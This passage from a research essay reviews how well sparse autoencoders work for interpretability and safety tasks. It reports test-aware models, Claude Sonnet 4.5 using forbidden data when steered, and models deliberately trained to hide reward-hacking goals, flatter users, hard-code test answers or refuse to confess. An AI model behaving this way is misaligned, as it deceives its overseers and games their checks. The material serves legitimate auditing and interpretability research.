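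The last condition was a change in the data between training and testing, which the team tried on eight tasks. The autoencoder classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, which its label, "mentions of living rooms", gave no reason to expect.

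An Anthropic team had reported a small advantage for autoencoders in October 2024, on a single data set about misuse of biology. That team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach, the share of data sets on which autoencoders did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probe still used only one token, so they built one that learns which tokens to attend to. When both methods could use either one token or many, the share fell to 8.7%.

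In contrast to Kantamneni's result, Gallifant and colleagues found that autoencoder classifiers beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, although they used only last-token probes for comparison. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions against attributing the whole difference to weak baselines, since the two studies also differ in their data, classifiers and choice of latents. Nobody has yet run the matched comparison that would settle the disagreement. Kantamneni's result covers far more data sets, and I expect most of it to stand.

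Readers raised other objections under *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's informal account of the study. One pointed out that the team had used the same layer for every task, which hurts a classifier that uses only a few latents more than one that can combine weak signals from the whole activation. An author agreed that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat but expected it to make little difference. The same reader argued that even an ideal autoencoder, with no error and a clear meaning for every latent, might do worse than ordinary probes on these tasks and still be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers. The author agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown concepts.

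### Detecting harmful requests

The test that did most to change priorities at Google DeepMind was on a practical safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith and colleagues, several of whom had helped build Gemma Scope, expected an ordinary probe to do better on familiar data, but thought a classifier using a few meaningful latents would hold up better against unfamiliar tricks.

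They trained on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two ways of making prompts innocent that had not appeared in training.

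The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. Classifiers with a handful of latents came close to perfect on familiar data but, contrary to the prediction, fell further behind the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that the autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, but training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

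Some of the loss came from information missing from the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on these reconstructions instead of the model's own activations. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, so an autoencoder could at best have matched it. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because the team had first used the autoencoder's latents to clean up the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. If the researchers had not removed such cues, the linear probe might have learned them. The researchers thought they could have found the cues in other ways,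 given more time.

Smith and colleagues couldn't say why their prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the model may use a simple concept that the autoencoder didn't learn. They found the result disheartening, but it wouldn't have changed their plans on its own. Together with AxBench, the probing study and a poor result on unlearning, it persuaded them to stop prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

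### Why labels give a probe an advantage

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions before the task is specified. It is trained to reconstruct ordinary activations from few latents, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may contribute very little to that. A probe is trained on labels for the task and can use any direction in the activations.

A simplified case shows what this is worth. Suppose that activations for harmful requests differ from the rest by a shift of length *δ* in one direction, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and that the noise is normally distributed and equal in every direction. A detector that reads a direction at an angle *θ* to the right one sees a shift of only *δ* cos *θ*. Its score is:

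$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *δ* = 3, a probe that finds the right direction scores 0.98. A latent 60 degrees away scores 0.86, even if it stands for something perfectly clear, such as violence. Combining several latents can bring the direction closer, but someone then needs labels to decide how to weigh them, and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture is still missing.

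A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its labels. With only a few examples, it may fit chance patterns. Researchers hoped autoencoders would help in such cases, but the tests with scarce and noisy data showed no advantage.

Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they could find concepts without labels, and I think these comparisons are a poor test of that. They do cover a large class of safety work in which people already know what they are looking for, such as bioweapons requests or lies. Labels for these are often cheap. AxBench's examples, for instance, cost under a cent per concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that anyone who knows clearly what they want to study is better off building a data set for it.

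### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose some knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon, while leaving its other abilities intact. Sparse autoencoders looked well suited to this, because a researcher could find the latents for the dangerous subject and switch them off. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024) on two small Gemma models with about two billion parameters each, using the biology questions from a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

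Setting the latents to zero didn't work, so the team had to push them to negative values, which moved the model's activations away from the concept. With a single biology latent, they could make the model fail some of the questions with few side effects. To remove several topics, they had to use many latents at once, which damaged other abilities about as much as, or more than, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing technique that fine-tunes the model. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve.

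Researchers have kept trying to use sparse autoencoders for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) appeared five months later, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* and *Neuralyzing the Trace* followed in September 2026. The important comparison is still with the best fine-tuning method at the same level of side effects, because almost any method can remove knowledge if there is no limit on how much it damages the model.

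### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

In most of AxBench's tasks, a user could have asked the model for what they wanted. Steering had a real purpose in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised the company's tests. More realistic tests, the obvious remedy, are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text that another language model wrote.

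Lindsey's team instead subtracted a direction for this awareness, which raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The DeepMind team says that when it worked on autoencoders in 2024, it would certainly have predicted that they would make steering against such an abstract concept easier.

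Suppressing a latent did change a model's behavior, though. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments on a feature, or latent, for "fake or suspicious content". In one test scenario, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it refused to use the data, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that it was breaking the rules. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that a feature for "rationalism and AI safety" had also grown stronger during training.

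Anthropic found that none of its interventions made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so the rise to 8% does not mean that the model was actually worse than its predecessors. The subtracted direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case the steering caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened but considers it important to check. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, Anthropic's researchers found that the features predicted bad behaviour only weakly.

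This comparison covers one case on one model, but it is telling. A method that needed only two prompts and a subtraction did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on a task that mattered, even though Anthropic had excellent autoencoders and people who knew how to use them.

### Where autoencoders won

Sparse autoencoders also beat simpler methods in some tests. The DeepMind team cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, such as names and addresses, but did worse when the text was only in English. Smith and colleagues mention a test in which latents were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, but they considered such tasks rather niche.

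The largest recent gains are in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026), which matches items written in one formal language with their counterparts in another. Latents scored higher than raw activations on three pairs of languages for computer-checked proofs: by 0.303 for Lean 4 and HOL Light, 0.141 for Lean 4 and Metamath, and 0.034 for Lean 4 and Isabelle. They also beat a plain comparison of the text by at least 0.15 on all three pairs.

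The advantage disappeared on ordinary programming languages. Latents were within about 0.01 of raw activations on six of the seven languages and 0.058 worse on C++, and the plain text comparison beat them on all seven. The proof results show that autoencoders can beat a baseline. But working with proofs is very different from detecting deception or harmful intent, and these results don't change the earlier findings on those tasks.

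### Who ran the tests, and how long they took

Defenders of the boom point out that researchers in the field found these problems themselves, and the dates and people involved largely support this.

| Test | Date | Months after *Towards Monosemanticity* | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | October 2024 | 12 | Farrell, Lau and Conmy, who also worked on the DeepMind report |
| AxBench | January 2025 | 15 | Mostly Stanford researchers |
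| Probing on 113 data sets | February 2025 | 16 | Two MIT researchers in Nanda's MATS stream, with senior co-authors |
| Harmful intent | March 2025 | 17 | DeepMind's interpretability team |

The probing study is the best example for the defence. Kantamneni and Engels, a graduate student, did it at MATS, and their co-authors included Nanda and Tegmark. All of them would have gained more from a positive result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the two lead authors wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had published a more favourable early version a few months before. If the project had stopped there, as a ten-week project easily might, it would have added another positive result to the literature.

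The correction also came from outside the programme. University researchers did most of the work on AxBench, and they thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents. Researchers in Israel, the United States and Denmark then showed that AxBench's assessment of sparse autoencoders had been too harsh. Researchers who only wanted good news about the method, or who had simply turned against it, would not have produced both results.

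The tests have also become part of normal practice for papers on new autoencoders, which in 2024 could have reported only reconstruction error and L0. In July 2026, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 113 labelled tasks to compare a new design with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The paper reports that the new design came out slightly behind in all ten repeats, by less than 0.007. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reported results on the 113 probing tasks for another new kind of autoencoder.

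The delay in making these comparisons is harder to defend, because linear probes were years old in 2023 and averaging two sets of activations takes a few lines of code. Stephen Casper had been asking for such comparisons since before the boom. Yet when Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in early 2025, after the boom's busiest year, they knew of only two earlier studies in which autoencoders had failed to help on a practical task. One of these was the unlearning paper.

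Part of the wait was reasonable. Gemma Scope came out only in the summer of 2024, and a failure on a tiny model would have been easy to dismiss as a problem of scale. AxBench and the probing study followed within about seven months. But newcomers already had autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and could easily have published a smaller probing study on that model by that summer. It wouldn't have settled the matter, but it might have persuaded some people designing the next variant to check first whether the existing ones were useful.

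## Whether the measures that papers improved meant anything

Many newcomers' papers during the boom reported that a new design rebuilt a model's activations more accurately than an old one with the same number of active latents. These gains didn't make sparse autoencoders better than simple probes at most practical tasks. They would still have been scientific progress if lower reconstruction error meant the latents were closer to the concepts a language model uses.

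### What a lower error shows

Google DeepMind's interpretability team produced some of the designs that improved this trade-off, including JumpReLU. In December 2025, the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 research by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity instead of proxy tasks. It had learned that the method still worked on the largest models and had found designs with lower error, but it couldn't say what the lower error meant.

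The team would be delighted with an error of zero but considers that highly unrealistic. Real autoencoders always leave something out, and nobody knows how much they can leave out and still be useful for a given purpose. Suppose one design captures 79% of the variance in a model's activations and a later one captures 85%. The second is more accurate, but a researcher looking for signs of a hidden goal still can't tell whether they are in the missing 15%.

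Average error is an especially poor measure of whether an autoencoder captures rare concepts. Suppose 100 concepts are active on a typical token, all equally strong and at right angles to one another, and a dangerous concept of the same strength appears on one token in 100,000. The dangerous concept accounts for one ten-millionth of the total squared size of the activations, so an autoencoder that missed it would have almost exactly the same error as one that captured it.

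The trade-off can improve even when the latents get worse. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". If training changes the "snake" latent's direction so that it also includes "starts with S", that latent can reconstruct the activation alone. The error stays the same and one fewer latent is active, so the trade-off improves. But the "starts with S" latent is now inactive on "snake", and anyone who uses it to find words starting with S will miss some of them for no obvious reason.

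In the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every activation it was given. It would have no reconstruction error and only one active latent per token, but it would explain nothing.

Researchers usually report the other common measure, the damage to the language model's predictions, in a generous way. The "loss recovered" score is:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

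Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and $H_0$ is its loss with zeros in their place. Zeros damage the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In Cunningham and colleagues' small model, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If zeros had raised the loss to 10, the score would have been 93%, even though the model had become much worse at predicting text.

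The DeepMind team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make you believe you were closer to your safety goal. The team doesn't think lowering reconstruction error passes this test, because it sees no clear goal that the error tracks. It also warns that researchers can game a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that only notices when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss all the lies that matter.

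### SAEBench, and designs that won on one measure only

SAEBench tried to replace the single trade-off with a broader set of tests. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the work at MATS, and David Chanin, another MATS participant, was one of the 15 authors. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text with the rebuilt activations |
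| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a written description which texts activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept such as the sentiment of a review |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general concept is silent on particular examples |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French |
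| Unlearning | Whether suppressing biology latents removes dangerous knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, such as gender when it should detect profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category harms the detector for that category and no other |

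The results confirmed what Bussmann and Leask had reported about their own design, BatchTopK. It had the best trade-off of the seven designs when fewer than about 100 latents were active per token. But a design's rank on that trade-off was a poor predictor of how it did on the other measures.

The clearest example was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann had also helped to develop. It requires a small group of latents to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on, which makes it harder for specific latents to absorb general ones. Matryoshka came only fifth on the old trade-off, but in the usual range of sparsity it scored best on five of the eight measures. It led by about 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. A newcomer who had invented it and checked only reconstruction would probably have abandoned it.

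Size had a similar effect. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, the two familiar measures, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores, generally improved, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate.

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly. Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the eight tasks, so a high score can show that one autoencoder is better than another without showing that either is worth using. Karvonen and colleagues still called the old trade-off necessary, though not sufficient.

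### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A measure of whether latents are meaningful should give low scores when there is little meaning to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on randomized versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the model's initial random weights, from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except the tables that convert tokens to and from activations.

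They also ran a control that gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. They then scored automated descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. Some readers compared the finding to a brain-imaging experiment that appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon.

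Other interpretability researchers quickly objected that the evaluation was at fault, not the autoencoders. Many latents in a random network fire on a single token. A description like "fires on the word *file*" is about the easiest to write and check, so these latents get excellent scores. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token latents and could make little sense of the rest.

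Heap and colleagues' data support the objection. They measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models the number grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random models the latents still responded to only one token or a few. The team has since changed the paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that identifies the measures as the problem.

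There is also a plausible reason why random networks contain something for an autoencoder to find. Suppose the input **x** to a layer is already a mixture of a few active concepts, **x** = *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are the concepts' directions and most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives:

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active. Language itself has this structure, because most words and topics are rare. The autoencoder may therefore be describing the text rather than anything the model computes, and it could get a good interpretability score either way.

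### Autoencoders with random parts

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model alone. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
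- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move a little, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started, which means an angle of no more than 37 degrees.

If the standard measures reward an autoencoder for discovering concepts, a normally trained one should easily beat all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents.

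| Autoencoder | Variance captured | Probing with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, only slightly below the fully trained one's 0.90. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over chance even though its directions meant nothing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

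Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. They compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. For instance, the frozen decoder was good at probing but poor at causal editing. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better at reconstruction in all of them, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

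The baselines are also less random than they sound. Two of them have one fully trained half, and the soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than an angle of 37 degrees suggests. This model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that starts at random and moves 37 degrees straight towards a concept reaches a similarity of 0.6, far above chance. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest similarity reachable this way fell to about 0.31. The causal editing score dropped only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so the extra freedom doesn't explain most of the result.

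An autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both random does much worse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested one on a Gemma Scope layer, with its threshold set so that the usual number of latents was active. It scored 0.29 on RAVEL and 0.69 on automated interpretability, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.70 and 0.79. So the measures detect some learning, but someone who saw only the 0.69 might think it was a respectable score.

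Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were present. They invented 3,200 concepts, gave each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and mixed about 20 at a time. In the more realistic version, where some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs captured about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

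In a simpler version, with every concept equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 concepts, while BatchTopK, its supposed successor, recovered three. This doesn't show that TopK is better at finding the concepts in a language model, and on Gemma, TopK's frozen baselines came just as close to it. Researchers know the right answer for artificial data only because they built the data themselves, and real activations may be quite different.

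One result in the paper favours the old measure, reconstruction error. The team also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with more realistic relationships between concepts. With 20 active latents, the designs ranked in the same order on variance captured as on how well they matched the true concepts. With 100 active latents, only two designs that were almost tied changed places. Reconstruction error may therefore be of some use for ranking designs at a fixed sparsity, even though it is a poor guide to how many concepts any of them has found.

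The team describes its work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. It recommends training the three baselines alongside any new design. Each baseline took about 12 hours to train on a single data-centre graphics card, which is usually feasible for a student project.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Early enthusiasts hoped to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that it would never lie. That requires the list to be roughly the same each time someone makes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

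Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, and only 30% were for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

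Some of the latents found in only one of the two autoencoders were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Even across nine training runs, about 35% of the latents in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others.

The older ReLU autoencoders were more consistent between runs than the newer TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, although they had the worst trade-off in SAEBench. This complicates the improvements reported in the 2024 papers. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat its latents as the complete set of features the model uses.

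Later work makes this less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The average is much higher than 42%, but the model, the layer and the matching rule were all different.

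Removing the latents that almost never came back barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable latents. They also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. Much of the disagreement between runs may be like that between two surveyors who describe the same ground using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. This is reassuring for someone who wants the autoencoder to capture the right information, but less so for someone who wants to interpret individual latents.

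### Testing the tests

SAEBench soon became the standard way to compare autoencoders, so its reliability mattered. In May 2026 Chanin, who had helped build it, published an audit of six of its measures. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which needs a different kind of model. He also included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 data sets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study instead of the original version's five.

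For the first test, he ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, so any difference in the scores was noise. For the second, he trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checked whether the ones that had recovered the true concepts best also got the highest scores. He couldn't include automated interpretability and RAVEL in this test because they need real language. For the third, he saved copies of autoencoders throughout their training to see whether scores rose over time and whether they could distinguish one design from another.

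SCR and TPP failed. Both involve removing a chosen number of latents, and the results depend heavily on that number.

| Measure | Variation between repeats | Correlation with recovery of true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | +0.70 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 39% | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8% | +0.60 |

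With 500 latents removed, better autoencoders got worse SCR scores. At the standard setting of 10, SCR's results look acceptable in the table, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true concepts, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP correlates fairly well with quality at 500, but the correlation was higher, at +0.71, on concepts that the autoencoders were too small to have learned, so TPP seems to respond to something other than quality. With 500 latents removed, both scores also fell during training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

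This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which it had led. The others were absorption, RAVEL and the original form of sparse probing.

The most reliable measure was sae-probes, but even it was poor at detecting small differences. When Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka, with three training runs each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant came out best in each set of runs. A student who trained each variant once and reported the best would mostly have been reporting chance variation between runs.

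### How far this supports the streetlight critique

Critics are right that researchers used the trade-off largely because it was convenient. Karvonen and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that the narrowness of other tests led many researchers to "default to optimizing the sparsity-fidelity tradeoff, despite its known limitations". The audit helps explain why, since reconstruction error separates similar designs more cleanly than any other measure. It therefore gives a newcomer a definite answer within days, but to a question of doubtful importance. Many papers that announced a better autoencoder in 2024 had shown only that it compressed activations better.

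Large reductions in reconstruction error were probably worth having, but the small ones that separated the later designs are much harder to defend. Trained autoencoders consistently beat random ones at reconstruction, and lower error went with better recovery of concepts on at least one artificial data set. An autoencoder also can't help with a task that depends on information it loses, and DeepMind's probes for harmful requests became less reliable when they used reconstructed activations.

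Defenders can reply that finding this out was itself a contribution, and that newcomers did a good share of the work. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues developed SCR and TPP as MATS fellows because they saw the lack of good measures as a "major bottleneck". Eighteen months later Chanin, also with support from MATS, showed that the two measures didn't work. The best replacement, sae-probes, used data sets from a MATS project.

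The reply is good but incomplete. Much of the checking came from outside MATS, including the studies of random networks and random baselines. Convenience also still influenced what researchers measured. SAEBench required every test to finish within one or two hours per autoencoder, and it recommended SCR and TPP partly because both can run on stored activations without running the language model again. That was sensible for a benchmark that students would use. Some of the lessons, such as repeating a run with new seeds and comparing it with a random control, apply to any method. The rest of the effort measured the quality of sparse autoencoders, and its value depends on whether people have a good use for them.

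## What sparse autoencoders proved useful for

In most of the tests that sparse autoencoders lost, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, steer towards or remove. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains much of the disagreement about the method. They think autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. If they are right, the comparisons with linear probes and prompting did not measure the main benefit of the boom in autoencoder research.

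### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks that start with a concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that end with one, such as finding what the most-clicked headlines have in common. They call the second kind of concept unknown, even if it turns out to be something as familiar as surprise, because the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand.

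Researchers can't answer the question about headlines with a linear probe, because training one requires a concept and labels. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents gives them up to 65,536 candidate concepts without their having to specify any in advance. They then keep those that meet some criterion, such as appearing more often in popular headlines.

Latents can be fairly unreliable and still work for this. Suppose a new model apologises in 30% of its responses and an older one in 10%, and a latent for apologies is a poor detector that fires on only 40% of the responses that contain one. It still fires on 12% of the new model's responses and 4% of the old one's, and in samples of 1,000 responses each, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researcher now knows to look at apologies, and can have a language model check every response for them and find the true difference of 20 percentage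 points. Peng and colleagues point out that the activations no longer matter at that stage.

Researchers need to retest the latents they find on fresh texts. Even if two sets of texts didn't differ at all, about 655 of the 65,536 latents would pass a test that has a 1% probability of accepting a latent by chance. Retesting those 655 on fresh texts would leave about seven.

One of the two main examples in *Position* comes from an Anthropic study of how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". As soon as the model had written that line, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" became active, which suggested that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. They probably would not have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" to look for this plan. The study used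 transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but use one layer to reconstruct the output of a later one.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were in, so its fit with those results is only weak support. Movva also led the study of headlines that is their other main example. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts, as a lot of safety work does. As a discovery method, an autoencoder should be compared with a language model rather than a probe, because a researcher who wants candidate concepts can ask a language model to read the texts and suggest some.

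### The search for a hidden goal

The safety task that best fits the idea of unknown concepts is auditing, in which investigators look for bad behaviour in a model without knowing what it will be. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up this kind of audit as a game, training a model to pursue a hidden goal and not to reveal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal.

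Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts this among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But Marks and colleagues also used methods that don't use the model's internals, such as having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. So the three wins don't show how much the autoencoder added.

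Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore reports on AI agents that played the same game repeatedly. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and a semantic search of the model's training data were key to winning.

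The agents' results are better evidence than those of the human game, since researchers can run agents with and without a given tool. However, Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it had used to develop them, and it credited interpretability tools as a group rather than autoencoders specifically. The search is also a big advantage that outside auditors may not have.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools much more broadly. The team came mainly from Anthropic's fellowship programme, MATS and Anthropic, and Aidan Ewart had been a lead author of the 2023 paper that helped start the boom. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All received further training,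 in a milder or stronger form, not to confess to it.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave "little benefit" on any type of target.

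Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without an autoencoder and eight times with one, because it could use latents for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But it succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and 15 times with each of two tools that didn't use the activations.

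The autoencoder sometimes produced the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, one latent represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might do better, so the result partly reflects Haiku 4.5's ability. The planted behaviours may also make methods that don't examine the model's internals look too good, since a model trained on documents about its own secret will tend to reproduce them. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

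A MATS project had found much the same a few months earlier. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hide a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. They gave a smaller model clues from each method and asked it to guess the secret. To choose which latents to show it, they scored each latent *f* as follows:

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

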